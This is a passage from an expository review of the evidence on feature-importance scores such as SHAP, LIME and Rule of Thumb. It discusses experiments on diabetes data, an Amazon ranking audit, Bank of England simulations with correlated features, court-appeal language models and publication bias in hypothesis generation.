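Makgoeng and colleagues' own figures contradict their statement that the ratios changed by less than 10% from the original trials. The COPD ratio with the selected criteria is 55% below the real trial's and 31% below the ratio with all available criteria, although the second comparison is uncertain because the smaller group gave a wide margin of error. A drop is also to be expected when researchers keep only the criteria that lower the ratio. To show that the relaxed criteria are safe to use, researchers would need to choose them with one set of records and test them on another or, better, in a new trial.

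### An uninformative feature with a high score

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) tested importance scores in a case where they knew the right answer in advance, which nobody did in the clinical examples. They altered a standard diabetes dataset so that age was no longer correlated with the disease, trained a model on it and calculated the scores. SHAP and LIME both gave age some importance, so a scientist who took the scores as a guide to the disease would have proposed a false hypothesis.

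Rawal and colleagues were testing their own method, Rule of Thumb (RoT), which gave age almost no importance. RoT uses predictions the model has already made to estimate how much knowing a feature's value should change our guess about the model's output. SHAP and LIME instead measure what happens when an input changes, which makes RoT better suited to this test. The model may actually have used age, perhaps to interpret another measurement, as in the earlier blood pressure example. If so, SHAP and LIME described the model correctly and were misleading only about diabetes.

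RoT can also miss features that matter. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it would give both switches in the earlier hallway example a score of zero. So although the diabetes test shows that SHAP and LIME can suggest a false hypothesis, it doesn't show that RoT is better at finding true ones.

Rawal and colleagues also re-created an investigation of Amazon by The Markup, a news organization. Outsiders can't run Amazon's ranking system, so the journalists had collected product listings and trained a model to imitate it. SHAP scores for that model ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important feature and product reviews as the second. Another imitation was equally accurate, at 69%, but had different scores. Amazon could reasonably object that the scores describe the auditor's model and not its own.

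### Credit and other financial models

Banks have similar reasons to worry about which model a score describes, because financial data contain many correlated features, such as the size of a loan and its monthly repayment. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how much this matters in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features each. The features were independent in one and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, and repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

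With independent features, every method ranked the features almost exactly by their true weights. With correlated features, typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and in some runs it was negative. Features with one of the three largest weights often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but they compared the scores with the weights that generated the data, not with what each trained model did. When features are correlated, a model can predict well while relying on the wrong ones, and a score that accurately described that model would disagree with those weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using scores to learn about borrowers than against using them to inspect a model. Because it is a simulation, it also doesn't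 show how often the scores have misled banks. Its results fit the earlier survey of 77 public datasets, in which retraining often changed the ranking of correlated features.

Cickovic and Serafino recall the Apple Card controversy of 2019, when women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar finances. Gender wasn't an input to the model, so no importance chart could have shown it. Investigating the complaint required comparing the limits given to similar men and women. They suggest grouping related features before scoring them, and also examining how a model's output changes when someone varies its inputs.

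### Behaviour in new conditions

A more general objection is that scores for individual inputs are a poor guide to what a model will do in new conditions. Each set of scores describes which parts of one input affected the model's output. A researcher has to compare scores across many inputs to find a pattern, and she might find the same pattern by looking at what the model's mistakes on test cases have in common. Either way, she learns little about inputs unlike the ones she examined.

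Importance scores can help people find new cases. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues gave people a tool that highlighted influential words to help them rewrite passages until a language classifier made a mistake. The people using it found failures that weren't in any test set. The scores helped them choose which words to change, but they had to rerun the classifier repeatedly to see what their changes did. The search was laborious and stayed close to the original passages.

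Recent work on language models hasn't tested the objection directly. Rawal and colleagues applied several methods to a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts, and measured how closely the highlighted passages matched those that law students had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, RoT scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. They acknowledge that this measures agreement with the students, not necessarily the quality of the explanations. A model could rely on the same passages as a law student in these cases and still fail when a court changes how it writes its judgments.

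Hong and Roth's experiment came closer, because the reader had to predict a language model's answer to a different question. But both questions were about the same passage, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar material. In a stronger test, people would see scores from ordinary inputs and then predict the model's answers after a deliberate change in conditions, such as a new type of document. A comparison group would see the same inputs and answers without the scores.

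Computing time is a further obstacle for large models. In the court experiment, a single SHAP explanation took an average of 22 minutes on ordinary hardware. RoT took 19 minutes for its first explanation and almost no time for each one after that. But RoT saves this time by never running the model on altered inputs, so it provides even less evidence of how the model would behave when conditions change.

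### The missing failures

Published cases can show that importance scores sometimes lead to a discovery, but not how often. If 20 teams in one field and 1,000 in another each follow up a hypothesis suggested by scores, and ten teams in each field succeed, the success rates are 50% and 1%. But if only the successes are published, the published record contains ten successes for each field.

Rawal and colleagues examined 1,151 research articles on explainable AI and science and found that 4.9%, or about 56, used explanations to propose new hypotheses. Of those, 70% used SHAP. These figures don't show how many of the hypotheses turned out to be true. The other articles didn't necessarily fail, since they may have been written for other purposes.

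Authors also have reasons to exaggerate what the scores contributed. Davis points out that the knot theorem became famous because of the AI rather than its importance to mathematics, which gave everyone involved an interest in emphasizing the AI's role. He doesn't accuse them of misreporting anything. But nobody gave the same data to other mathematicians with only conventional statistics, so we can't tell how much the network and its scores added.

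Critics also select their cases. Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts they tested, and Rawal and colleagues chose a test that suited their own method. To estimate the success rate of hypotheses drawn from importance scores, researchers would have to register each one as soon as they form it, test all of them by experiment and publish every result. For comparison, they would also have to publish the results for hypotheses from a simpler method, such as ranking features by correlation with the outcome.
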